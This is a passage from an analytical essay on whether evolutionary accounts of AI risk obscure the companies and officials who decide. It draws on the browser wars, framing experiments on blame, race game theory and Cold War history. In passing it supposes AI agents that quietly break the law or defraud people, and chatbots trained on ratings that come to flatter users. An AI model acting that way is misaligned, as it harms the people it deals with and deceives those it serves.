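The same history can also be told by naming who made the decisions. In 1995 Netscape's Navigator was the leading browser. That May, Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, told his executives that the internet was now of the highest importance to the company. Microsoft worried, among other things, that programs might come to run inside a browser on any computer, making its Windows operating system less necessary. It gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, included it with Windows and forbade computer manufacturers to remove it. In 1996 it offered AOL, a large American online service, a place on the Windows desktop, and in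 return AOL promoted Internet Explorer and almost stopped distributing Navigator. Microsoft also threatened to stop making its Office software for Apple's computers, and in 1997 Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser.

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. An appeal court threw out that order the following year, but it agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through the restrictions on manufacturers and the deal with AOL. The eventual settlement allowed manufacturers to hide Internet Explorer and promote its rivals.

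By then Netscape had lost to Internet Explorer, which had more than 90 percent of the market in the early 2000s. With little market share left to gain, Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. The complaints about speed and security that Hendrycks mentions grew during those years. Firefox, whose developers had started from code that Netscape made public, began taking users from Internet Explorer in 2004.

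Google launched Chrome in 2008. It was fast, and Google also advertised it on its own search page and paid computer manufacturers and software companies to distribute it. In Europe, the Norwegian browser company Opera had complained about Microsoft's bundling. Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2009 that it would show Windows users a choice of browsers, but failed to show it to about 15 million of them. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. In 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because Google required phone makers that wanted its app store to install Chrome too. A court later reduced Google's fine slightly. Microsoft decided in 2018 to rebuild its Edge browser on code that Google publishes.

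The evolutionary version has strengths. It explains why Microsoft eventually lost, even though it had the money, the operating system and the intention to win. Millions of people separately found a browser they liked better, and Microsoft could not stop them all from switching. It also explains why the surviving browsers are so alike. A firm that ignores a popular feature tends to lose users, whoever runs it.

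But the evolutionary version cannot explain why users put up with a neglected browser for years, or why its maker neglected it. It is also imprecise about who did what and when. Hendrycks offers Chrome as his example of a browser that developed tabs and pop-up blockers, though Opera and Firefox had both features years earlier. He dates the final version of Internet Explorer to 2022, but the last major version came out in 2013, and 2022 is when Microsoft withdrew the program. Most importantly, the named version includes things that people could change. Two governments took action over Microsoft's contracts and bundling, which they could not have done over an environmental advantage.

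The version with names can also mislead readers into crediting executives and judges with too much. Internet Explorer gained users in the 1990s partly because it became a good browser. It was already losing users when the European choice screen appeared, so it is hard to say how much difference the screen made.

An account that named Microsoft would have served Hendrycks better, because Internet Explorer is an example of something he fears in AI agents, a product that is hard to remove. Microsoft built this trait into the browser and wrote it into its contracts, so it did not arise through blind variation.

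### How executives and campaigners write about AI

People who make decisions about AI can also leave themselves out of their accounts of it. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined how the most powerful people in AI write about it. He listed 19 of them, including the heads of the leading AI companies and partners in venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic. He then searched for essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017, and found 32. He kept 14, two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject. Elon Musk was on the list but had published nothing that qualified.

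Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences that expressed or disagreed with what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He weighted the labels, adjusted for the length of the text and subtracted the total against the doctrine from the total for it.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. The label for the second idea covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so the ten texts did not necessarily all call progress inevitable. The executives also differed a great deal. A 2023 text by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, scored strongly against the doctrine, while a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen scored strongly for it. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself and treats the scores only as a rough guide to which texts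 deserve closer reading.

In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that AI's new abilities will let us enjoy enormous prosperity. Pérez-Urbina observes that this makes AI the active party and humanity a passive beneficiary. Altman then says that "we" have worked out how to turn sand into computer chips and chips into AI, which makes humanity active but still leaves out OpenAI. A "we" this broad can hide a company as well as a passive verb can, because very few of the world's eight billion people had any say in building these systems, and Altman had more than almost anyone.

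*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos from rival camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity, Andreessen wants to build it as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised groups. The paper examines how each text pictures the future, society and science, and how much choice it leaves to people, and concludes that all three are deterministic.

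"Deterministic" is too strong a word for the MIRI and DAIR texts, because both make conditional claims. MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments halt development, and DAIR expects injustices to continue unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev also compare only one text from each camp, so they cannot show how typical any of them is. Their comparison is more useful for showing whose choices each text treats as important: governments for MIRI, entrepreneurs for Andreessen and communities for DAIR.

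Andreessen's description of markets as "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system" is the closest to an evolutionary account among the passages the two studies quote. He means it as praise. But he describes the market as exploring and adapting, without mentioning the investors who decide which companies get money. He co-founded one of the largest venture capital firms in the world, which makes those decisions. Neither study measured whether such wording affects readers.

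### The missing opponents

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, worries that a different group of people is missing from accounts in which AI harms society gradually. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?*, dated August 2026, examines two of these accounts in depth. One is the gradual disempowerment account by Kulveit and colleagues. The other is by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption could build up until society collapses. Jedlička does not discuss Hendrycks.

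Jedlička calls both accounts technologically deterministic because, he says, they contain plenty of positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it. Yet people who lose their jobs or their privacy tend to object. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects some societies to resist, others to adapt and some to fall into open conflict, so he thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

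Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opponents is incomplete. But Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason to expect resistance to fail: governments with AI-enhanced security forces could suppress a revolt. Jedlička mentions this argument but considers it too brief. His own examples are mixed, since the machine-breakers lost, and he admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any upheaval, and he does not say under what conditions resistance would succeed.

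His criticism could also apply to Hendrycks's dark story, in which companies and countries may resist but no union or electorate does. But the criticism concerns people who might stop the process, and a writer could include all of them without saying who is driving it.

### AI as a domestic animal

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich return attention to the people who decide by using a different biological comparison, dog breeding. They agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but note that the conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders wanted friendly dogs and rarely bred from those that attacked people.

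Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only when selection is blind. Hendrycks discusses the distinction between blind selection and breeding in an appendix, but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a point about theory, but think the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

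Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. AI systems are clearly domesticated by this test, at least up to the time of writing. People at OpenAI decided what to train and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

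They do not offer a theory of responsibility, but their comparison points towards one. If somebody controls which systems have successors, that person can be asked about any harmful trait, though they may never have wanted it. People bred bulldogs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. An early breeder might fairly have pleaded ignorance, but a breeder who can hear the parents wheezing and breeds from them anyway cannot.

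Similarly, a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings may not have intended it to flatter them, but if the company notices the flattery and releases the chatbot anyway, it has made a decision. In his later essay, Boudry observes that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genetics, and that AI developers may also have to select systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work. That lack of understanding would excuse a developer for some surprises, but not for faults that were visible in the system's behaviour.

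Who counts as the breeder is less clear. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the argument, Boudry (2025) says that the pressures on AI come from designers, programmers, consumers and regulators. That includes nearly everyone. His phrase about dogs, "humans call the shots", is not much more informative than saying that nature does. The test of who controls reproduction gives a narrower answer. A person who prefers one chatbot to another is like someone buying a puppy, who affects which puppies are profitable but does not choose the parents. In AI, the company's managers make the equivalent choice.

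One objection is that breeders compete too. A kennel that produces healthy bulldogs with longer noses may win no prizes and lose its customers to kennels that win them. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection themselves, asking whether rival companies might breed dangerous AI systems that none of them wanted.

Boudry answers that fierce competition need not make products dangerous, because customers choose the products and generally want safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, and so has nuclear power. He adds that rival states may want killer robots, but not robots that turn on their makers.

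These examples are weaker than they look. An airline's passengers are on board when it crashes, so they have good reason to care, but the user of an AI agent that quietly breaks the law may profit while others bear the harm. For nuclear power, Boudry gives much of the credit to public fear and admits that regulation has been severe, so the case is better evidence for political pressure than for customer choice. The point about rival states does not address Hendrycks's example of the commanders who knowingly accept that risk.

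So the reply is right that breeders are not free to select whatever they like. But people also decide the terms on which breeders compete. In Britain, the Kennel Club writes the standards that judges use to assess pedigree dogs. After a 2008 BBC documentary about inherited disease, the club revised many of them, including the bulldog's. The standard was part of an individual breeder's environment, but the Kennel Club could amend it.

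### Is it enough to name corporations and militaries?

Hendrycks could fairly object that he does name the people who decide. In his abstract, he attributes the danger to "competitive pressures among corporations and militaries". His whole argument is that competition between companies may end in catastrophe, so it would be odd to accuse him of shielding them. This is a good answer to the claim that evolutionary accounts leave out human institutions altogether.

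Whether naming a class of actor is enough depends on what the reader wants to do. A council that learns motorists are speeding past a school can install a camera or narrow the road without knowing who they are, but it needs their number plates to fine them. Similarly, "corporations" is specific enough for someone designing a rule to bind every AI developer, which is mostly what Hendrycks wants to do, but not for someone asking whether a particular company acted wrongly or could have acted differently.

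The comparison with motorists also makes the evolutionary accounts look more plausible than they are, because there are so many motorists. No single driver has much effect on the traffic, so it makes sense to treat the traffic as an environment that each of them faces. But there are only a few leading AI developers. In the market shares that Pérez-Urbina used to draw up his list, five companies held 86 percent of the market for generative AI models, and Microsoft alone held 39 percent. There may be millions of AI agents, but a handful of firms decide what most of them are like, and each firm's actions are a large part of what the others call competitive pressure.

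A class name can also cover actors in very different positions. In 1996 Microsoft and Netscape were both corporations under competitive pressure, but Microsoft wrote the licence terms for Windows and Netscape had to compete under them. A reader who learns only that "corporations" were competing cannot tell which one set the terms.

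## Does such language change whom people blame and what rivals do?

Language that leaves out the people making the decisions does harm only if it changes what readers think or do. Readers might blame a company less, or see less point in regulating it. Those who run a rival company or a government might also conclude that everyone else is about to race, and start racing too. Psychologists have tested the effect of wording on blame fairly directly, but using descriptions of restaurant fires rather than of AI companies. The evidence on how rivals react comes mostly from theory and history.

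### The burning napkin

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two versions of a story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Both versions described the same events, but half the students read that she "ignited the napkin" and "toppled the candle", while the other half read that the napkin "had ignited" and the candle "toppled". The students rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

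Students who read that she did these things rated her blame at 4.83 and charged her $935, on average. The others rated it at 4.01 and charged her $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random student from the first group would blame her more than a random student from the second about 65 percent of the time. That is a large effect for changing a few verbs, though the wording was far from determining how much students blamed her.

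In the next study, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The choice of verbs still made a difference of $153, more than a quarter of the roughly $549 added by raising the panel's rating from 1 to 7.

A third study used a real event that almost all of the 589 participants had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. Participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39 percent when participants read that he tore the costume and 30 percent when they read that the costume tore. The share for chance rose from 34 to 43 percent, while Jackson's hardly changed. The wording had this effect even on people who watched the video. This shift of some blame from a person to chance is close to what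 critics of evolutionary language fear.

The effect seems to be real in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the two restaurant studies with a large American sample and got the same results. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the money. In *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, Posavec tested other stories in Croatian and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on penalties. The American figures may therefore not apply everywhere.

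Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether wording influences blame or reflects it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Juries convicted in 77 percent of cases where the record contained "burned it" and 57 percent where it contained "it burned". Zhou, Smith and Lee's *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* examined more than 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. How often posters used the passive about themselves differed with the verdict they received. But a witness may well say "he burned it" because the defendant plainly did. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* describes an experiment in which participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the damage was intentional were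 more likely to use verbs with a person as the subject. Similarly, an author may write that AI designs "spread" because he already believes that nobody in particular is to blame.

The restaurant fire also differs from AI in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Both versions name Mrs Smith, so readers know whom they could blame, whereas a text about AI may mention no company. She also caused the fire by accident, whereas a company chooses to drop a safety check. Fausey and Boroditsky distinguish sentences like "the costume ripped" from the passive voice, which they did not test. Their results are therefore more relevant to verbs like "spread" and "perish" than to passives like Hendrycks's "oversight will be removed".

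### If nobody could have done otherwise

An evolutionary account might also persuade readers that a company they can name had no choice, and so lead them to excuse it. The most closely related experiments concern a much broader idea, that nobody has free will.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) asked 30 undergraduates to read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Some read an argument that free will is an illusion, and the others read a passage that did not discuss free will. They then did 20 sums on a computer, having been told that it would show the answers by mistake unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the argument against free will let 14 answers appear on average, and the others about 10. In a second experiment, with 122 undergraduates, those who had read statements in favour of determinism and could mark their own tests paid themselves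 more than the other groups received.

These results have not replicated well. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first experiment with 621 participants, some of whom read an easier text arguing against free will. Neither text changed what people believed or how much they cheated. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts, all marked as failures, though two come from the same Many Labs project.

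Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*. Arguments against free will weakened belief in it slightly, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The apparent effect on antisocial behaviour came mainly from small studies and disappeared when the researchers corrected for this. Nine of the experiments measured punishment, the outcome closest to blame. People who had read that free will is an illusion punished others slightly less, by 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. The experiments do not show that determinism makes people more lenient, but they are too few to rule it out.

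They also test a stronger idea than technological determinism, since someone can believe that competition will produce dangerous AI and still think that each manager freely chose to take part. Crick's argument would excuse Mrs Smith, the managers and the reader, while an argument about market pressure would excuse at most the managers, which might make it more convincing to a reader.

### Beasts and viruses

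Biological language could also influence which remedies people prefer. In experiments published in 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky told some participants that crime was a beast preying on a fictional city and others that it was a virus infecting the city. About three quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing and punishment, compared with just over half of those who read about a virus. The remaining participants in both groups tended to propose social reforms.

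Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the study in 2014 and added a version without either metaphor. They found no difference between the versions in four experiments. Reading about crime increased people's support for enforcement whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and that the metaphors still had an effect once they allowed for this.

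Metaphors can probably influence policy preferences under some conditions, but the effect is fragile even when two metaphors are chosen to push opinion in opposite directions. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe that people are drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language". This caution applies to critics of evolutionary wording as well as to defenders who hope that the right biological image will frighten governments into acting.

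### What experiments on AI have tested

A limited search found no experiments on evolutionary wording, and none that presented AI as inevitable and then measured how much readers blamed its developers. Some related work exists, but its findings are mixed.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 7,867 American adults took part. Some read a short message about AI before answering questions, while a control group read no message. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that explaining how people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results made readers less likely to think that AI works without humans.

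That suggests naming the people involved changes how readers picture AI. But readers can see that humans are involved without holding a company responsible. The messages also focused on bias, and because the comparison group read nothing, the effect may come from reading any explanation rather than from the mention of humans.

FrameWorks Institute also says that, before anyone explains AI to them, people tend to regard it as an objective tool. When it does harm, they therefore blame the individual who used it rather than the company or the market behind it, and so underestimate the need for regulation. If this is right, an evolutionary account could direct more attention to the industry, because it at least blames competition between developers, whereas many readers would otherwise have blamed a careless user. Critics instead compare the evolutionary account with one that names the company.

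The organisation also recommends telling people that AI is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this reassured participants who had feared that AI might take over. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, says that separating AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear". It may, but whether people can keep control of a system does not depend on whether it is conscious, so the message can make readers feel more in control than they are.

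In the other relevant experiment, a fatalistic text made people less passive. Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience to decide whether a company should use AI for hiring or lending. Before their second decision, a third read an opinion article arguing that AI can never be free of bias, another third read that algorithms may be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing. Those who read that bias is unavoidable became less willing to recommend the system, by 0.28 standard deviations, and expected more lawsuits.

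These managers could still choose not to use AI, and they had a good reason not to, because they had read that harm was unavoidable if they did. If they had read that every company would use AI whatever they decided, they might have reacted quite differently. The two articles also came from different magazines and made different arguments, so fatalism was not the only difference between them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that gloomy language makes people give up.

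A direct test of whether evolutionary wording changes blame would need three versions of the same story. A company stops checking its AI agents after losing customers to a rival that does not check, and an agent then defrauds someone. In the first version, the managers decide to drop the checks. In the second, competition leads to the removal of the checks. In the third, the market selects against checked agents. All three would have to give the same facts about the rival, the lost customers and what the managers knew. Otherwise, readers of the evolutionary version might reasonably blame the company less because they had learned more about the pressure on it, rather than because of the wording.

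Participants would then say how much they blamed the company, its rival and the government, how much compensation the company should pay, and whether they supported a law requiring checks. Half of each group could also read that such failures are inevitable, to separate the effect of that claim from the effect of the vocabulary. To detect an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 readers per version, many more than Fausey and Boroditsky had. They should also repeat the questions a week later, since an effect that fades by then would matter little for public opinion.

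### Predictions that change what they predict

A company's managers may read the same story and wonder what their rivals will do. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but becomes true because people act on it. In another example, white trade unionists kept out Black workers because they believed Black workers would break strikes. Because they were shut out of union jobs, some Black workers took work during strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief.

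Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they describe. If a radio station forecasts a jam on the bridge, enough drivers may take the tunnel to keep the bridge clear. Merton had given a larger example in 1936. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow ever poorer, which helped persuade workers to organise, and their organising slowed or prevented what he had predicted.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička uses Merton's idea to criticise forecasts of disaster from AI. He argues that what people do will depend on how they interpret AI as well as on what it can do, and that most such forecasts leave this out. The criticism is fair, but it does not show whether a particular forecast will bring the disaster closer or help prevent it.

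In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge accepted that companies and states were already competing to some extent, but argued that describing this as a race was dangerous in itself. Such talk could crowd out discussion of how to make AI safe and share its benefits. It could also start a real race, because a government that believes others are trying to win has a reason to join in. Developers in a hurry might then neglect safety, and conflict between states might become more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed talking about AI as a shared project for the common good.

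They argued for a view of what such language does but did not measure its effects. Government documents are consistent with part of their argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research by Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, and used this to call for leadership and government action. Governments that described AI as inevitable still wanted to act, often to get ahead.

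### Two laboratories

A simple game shows when such talk could matter. Laboratories A and B each have a risky new system and can either hold it back for more testing or race to release it. The table gives invented scores for how well each laboratory does overall, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both hold back. But a laboratory that holds back alone gets nothing, so A has to guess what B will do. Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B holds back. A's expected scores are:

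Hold back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better if 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will hold back, A expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Now suppose that speeches about an unstoppable race lower A's estimate to 60 percent. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. If B has heard the same speeches, it races too. Each laboratory then gets 2 instead of 4, and the resulting race appears to confirm the speeches.

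Neither laboratory wanted a race. A might race even if it knows that B would prefer to hold back, because it suspects that B doesn't trust A. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, A's beliefs about B no longer affect its choice. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back for any value of p. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both laboratories therefore race and get 2 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They would race whatever they heard, so in this version speeches about a race do no harm and reassuring speeches don't help.

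The more a laboratory can gain by racing alone, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, it needs to be just over 50 percent sure. If the payoff is 3.5, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure.

Much of the dispute over evolutionary language is about what laboratories gain by racing. When Hendrycks writes that companies which resist "will simply be outcompeted", he implies that a laboratory gains by racing whatever its rival does. If he is right, saying so doesn't change how laboratories behave. The critics' fear makes sense only if a laboratory does better by holding back when its rival does too. In that case, his sentence could help to destroy the trust that both need to hold back.

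But a warning may also change how a laboratory scores the outcomes. Hendrycks argues that the race could end badly for everyone, including the winner. Suppose this persuades both laboratories to lower their scores for racing by 1, so that a lone racer gets 2 and two racers get 1 each. Holding back is now better whenever p is above 1/3. Even if the warning also lowers A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back from 80 to 50 percent, A still holds back, since it expects 2 from holding back and 1.5 from racing. Under the original scores, the same drop would have made A race. So a warning that rivals will race is most dangerous when it leaves out that the race could end badly for everyone.

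Merton thought the way to stop self-fulfilling prophecies was to change institutions. Bank failures fell sharply in the United States after the government began to insure deposits in the 1930s. Customers of an insured bank had little reason to rush to withdraw their money, whatever they heard. A fine of 2.5 for racing would have the same effect on the laboratories. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, racing would then have a lower payoff than holding back, whatever the rival did, so talk of a race would no longer give the laboratories a reason to race.

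People do not always play such games as the theory predicts. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published experiments in 2004 in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma for money. About two thirds cooperated in the first round when the experimenters called it the Community Game, but only about a third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. The payments were the same in both cases, so in theory the name should not have affected how people played.

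In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues investigated why a game's name affects how much people cooperate. They found a similar effect when both players chose at the same time, but it vanished when one player could see the other's move before choosing. They concluded that the name changes what players expect of each other rather than how much they value cooperation. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other person to, even when cheating would pay them more. For them, a prisoner's dilemma is in effect a stag hunt, so the way others describe the situation can affect whether they cooperate.

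This is the best experimental support for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, though the participants played for small sums. The head of an AI company has investors to satisfy and knows far more about a rival than its choice in one game. Researchers could get closer to the situation of AI companies by having participants read either an evolutionary or an ordinary account of competition between them, and then play both versions of the laboratory game for money.

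### The missile gap and the ozone layer

During the Cold War, a mistaken belief about a rival helped drive an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

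In September 1961, helped by spy satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably four. The United States already had several times as many, so the gap was in its favour. Kennedy's government still went on expanding its forces, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own forces, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought that the American build-up had contributed to the Soviet one.

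Although the Soviet lead was imaginary, the two countries were rivals, and the air force and its supporters in Congress would have wanted more missiles anyway. The case supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that talk of falling behind can speed up a race. It is discouraging about the remedy, because the programmes that the mistake had helped to justify were well under way by the time the analysts corrected it.

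A warning about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, had the opposite effect. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further national rules, partly because foreign competitors would gain from them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont endorsed international limits. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a ban. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA estimated in 2009 that, without such controls, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

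The prediction failed because people believed it, but their belief alone would not have been enough. DuPont expected to be able to sell substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so anyone who kept producing CFCs alone had less to gain. Governments also knew from the warning which gases to control. The warning would probably have achieved much less if its only message had been that producers who gave up CFCs would lose customers to those who did not, although that was also true.

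## Would any firm or state in the same position be pushed the same way?

DuPont's complaint about foreign competitors was partly justified, because any other company that gave up CFCs alone would also have lost customers to them. Defenders of evolutionary accounts think much of AI development works like this. If a company's managers drop a safety check, they argue, other managers in the same position would have dropped it too, or lost the market to a company that did. If they are right, firing the managers may satisfy the public for a while, but their replacements will also drop safety checks.

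### Change the person, keep the situation

This reply is a structural explanation, one that accounts for an outcome by the position people occupy and the constraints on them rather than by who they are. One way to check such an explanation is to imagine a different person or firm in the same position, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the outcome would be different. This is called a substitution test.

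At a concert, the people in the front row stand up, so those behind them stand too, and soon the whole hall is standing. Anyone else in row 20 would also have stood, because nobody there can see the stage while seated. But if the people in the front row had preferred to sit, the whole hall would have stayed seated. The structural explanation is therefore correct for most of the audience, but not for the people in the front row.

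Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that AI policy needs more explanations of this kind. People who work on the subject tend to sort the dangers into accidents and misuse, and so concentrate on one engineer or one criminal whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, the risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

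The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls something similar a "robust agent-agnostic process". Such a process is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", according to the definition quoted in *AI alignment reading group*, a seminar announcement. Critch regards wars and economies as obvious examples, and thinks a few such processes could threaten humanity's survival as automation improves.

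Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the woman early enough to stop. They say engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

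Other engineers in the same jobs would have had the same reasons, but another chief executive might have given them more time. Uber resumed testing that December with two employees in each car and automatic braking switched on. The company was under public scrutiny by then, so its situation had changed. But rivals were still developing self-driving cars, which suggests that competition had never required Uber to test without automatic braking.

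### From free choice to a narrow path

Dafoe has also proposed a general theory of how competition limits people's choice of technology. In his article on technological determinism, he calls it military–economic adaptationism.

The theory begins with a small group of people who can adopt or refuse a technology for any reason, such as taste, religion or politics. But keeping up a way of life takes resources, and spreading it takes more, so the group sooner or later competes with others for land, money or customers. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group. War also constrains them, because a society that does well in trade may still lose to a neighbour's army. Over centuries, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in whatever affects wealth and military strength, though they may still differ in music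 and cooking.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered the old argument that technology merely opens a door by saying that competition "forces us through".

According to the theory, competition can shape governments and firms without constant wars and bankruptcies, because they can foresee a defeat and change course before it happens. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. Aircraft designers do something similar when they test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible, since wars are rare, but also harder to test. A government that arms itself because it expects an attack can look just like one that does so because it admires military power.

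Dafoe's best example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gun-making under central control, and in Dafoe's telling the country lost the technology. That exaggerates the loss, because historians have found that villagers kept many guns, often to protect crops from animals. But Japan did fall far behind Western weaponry for two centuries, and nobody conquered it. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, demanded trade and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years later a new government took power and began to copy Western industry and arms.

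Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had given Japan a freedom that a country on the Asian steppes would not have had. In this debate's terms, Japan had discretion, meaning a range of actions it could take without losing its position. Steamships reduced that range.

The case fits the theory well, but it also shows how little the theory predicts about any one country. China lost a war to Britain in 1842, but its rulers modernised much less thoroughly than Japan's later did, and in 1895 it lost a war to Japan. The theory allows for both outcomes, because competition can either convert a society or defeat it, but the difference mattered a great deal to the Chinese. Perry was acting on orders from the American government, which could have decided to leave Japan alone. It might be true that any country in Japan's position would have had to open its ports, but it is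 not true that any country in America's position would have sent the ships.

Dafoe thinks the determinist view, in which competition drives outcomes, is most accurate on a large scale and over long periods, while someone who looks closely at a single project will find people making real choices. He compares this to the study of water. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on the surface, but the moon explains the tides, and a specialist in ripples would be wrong to dismiss its influence.

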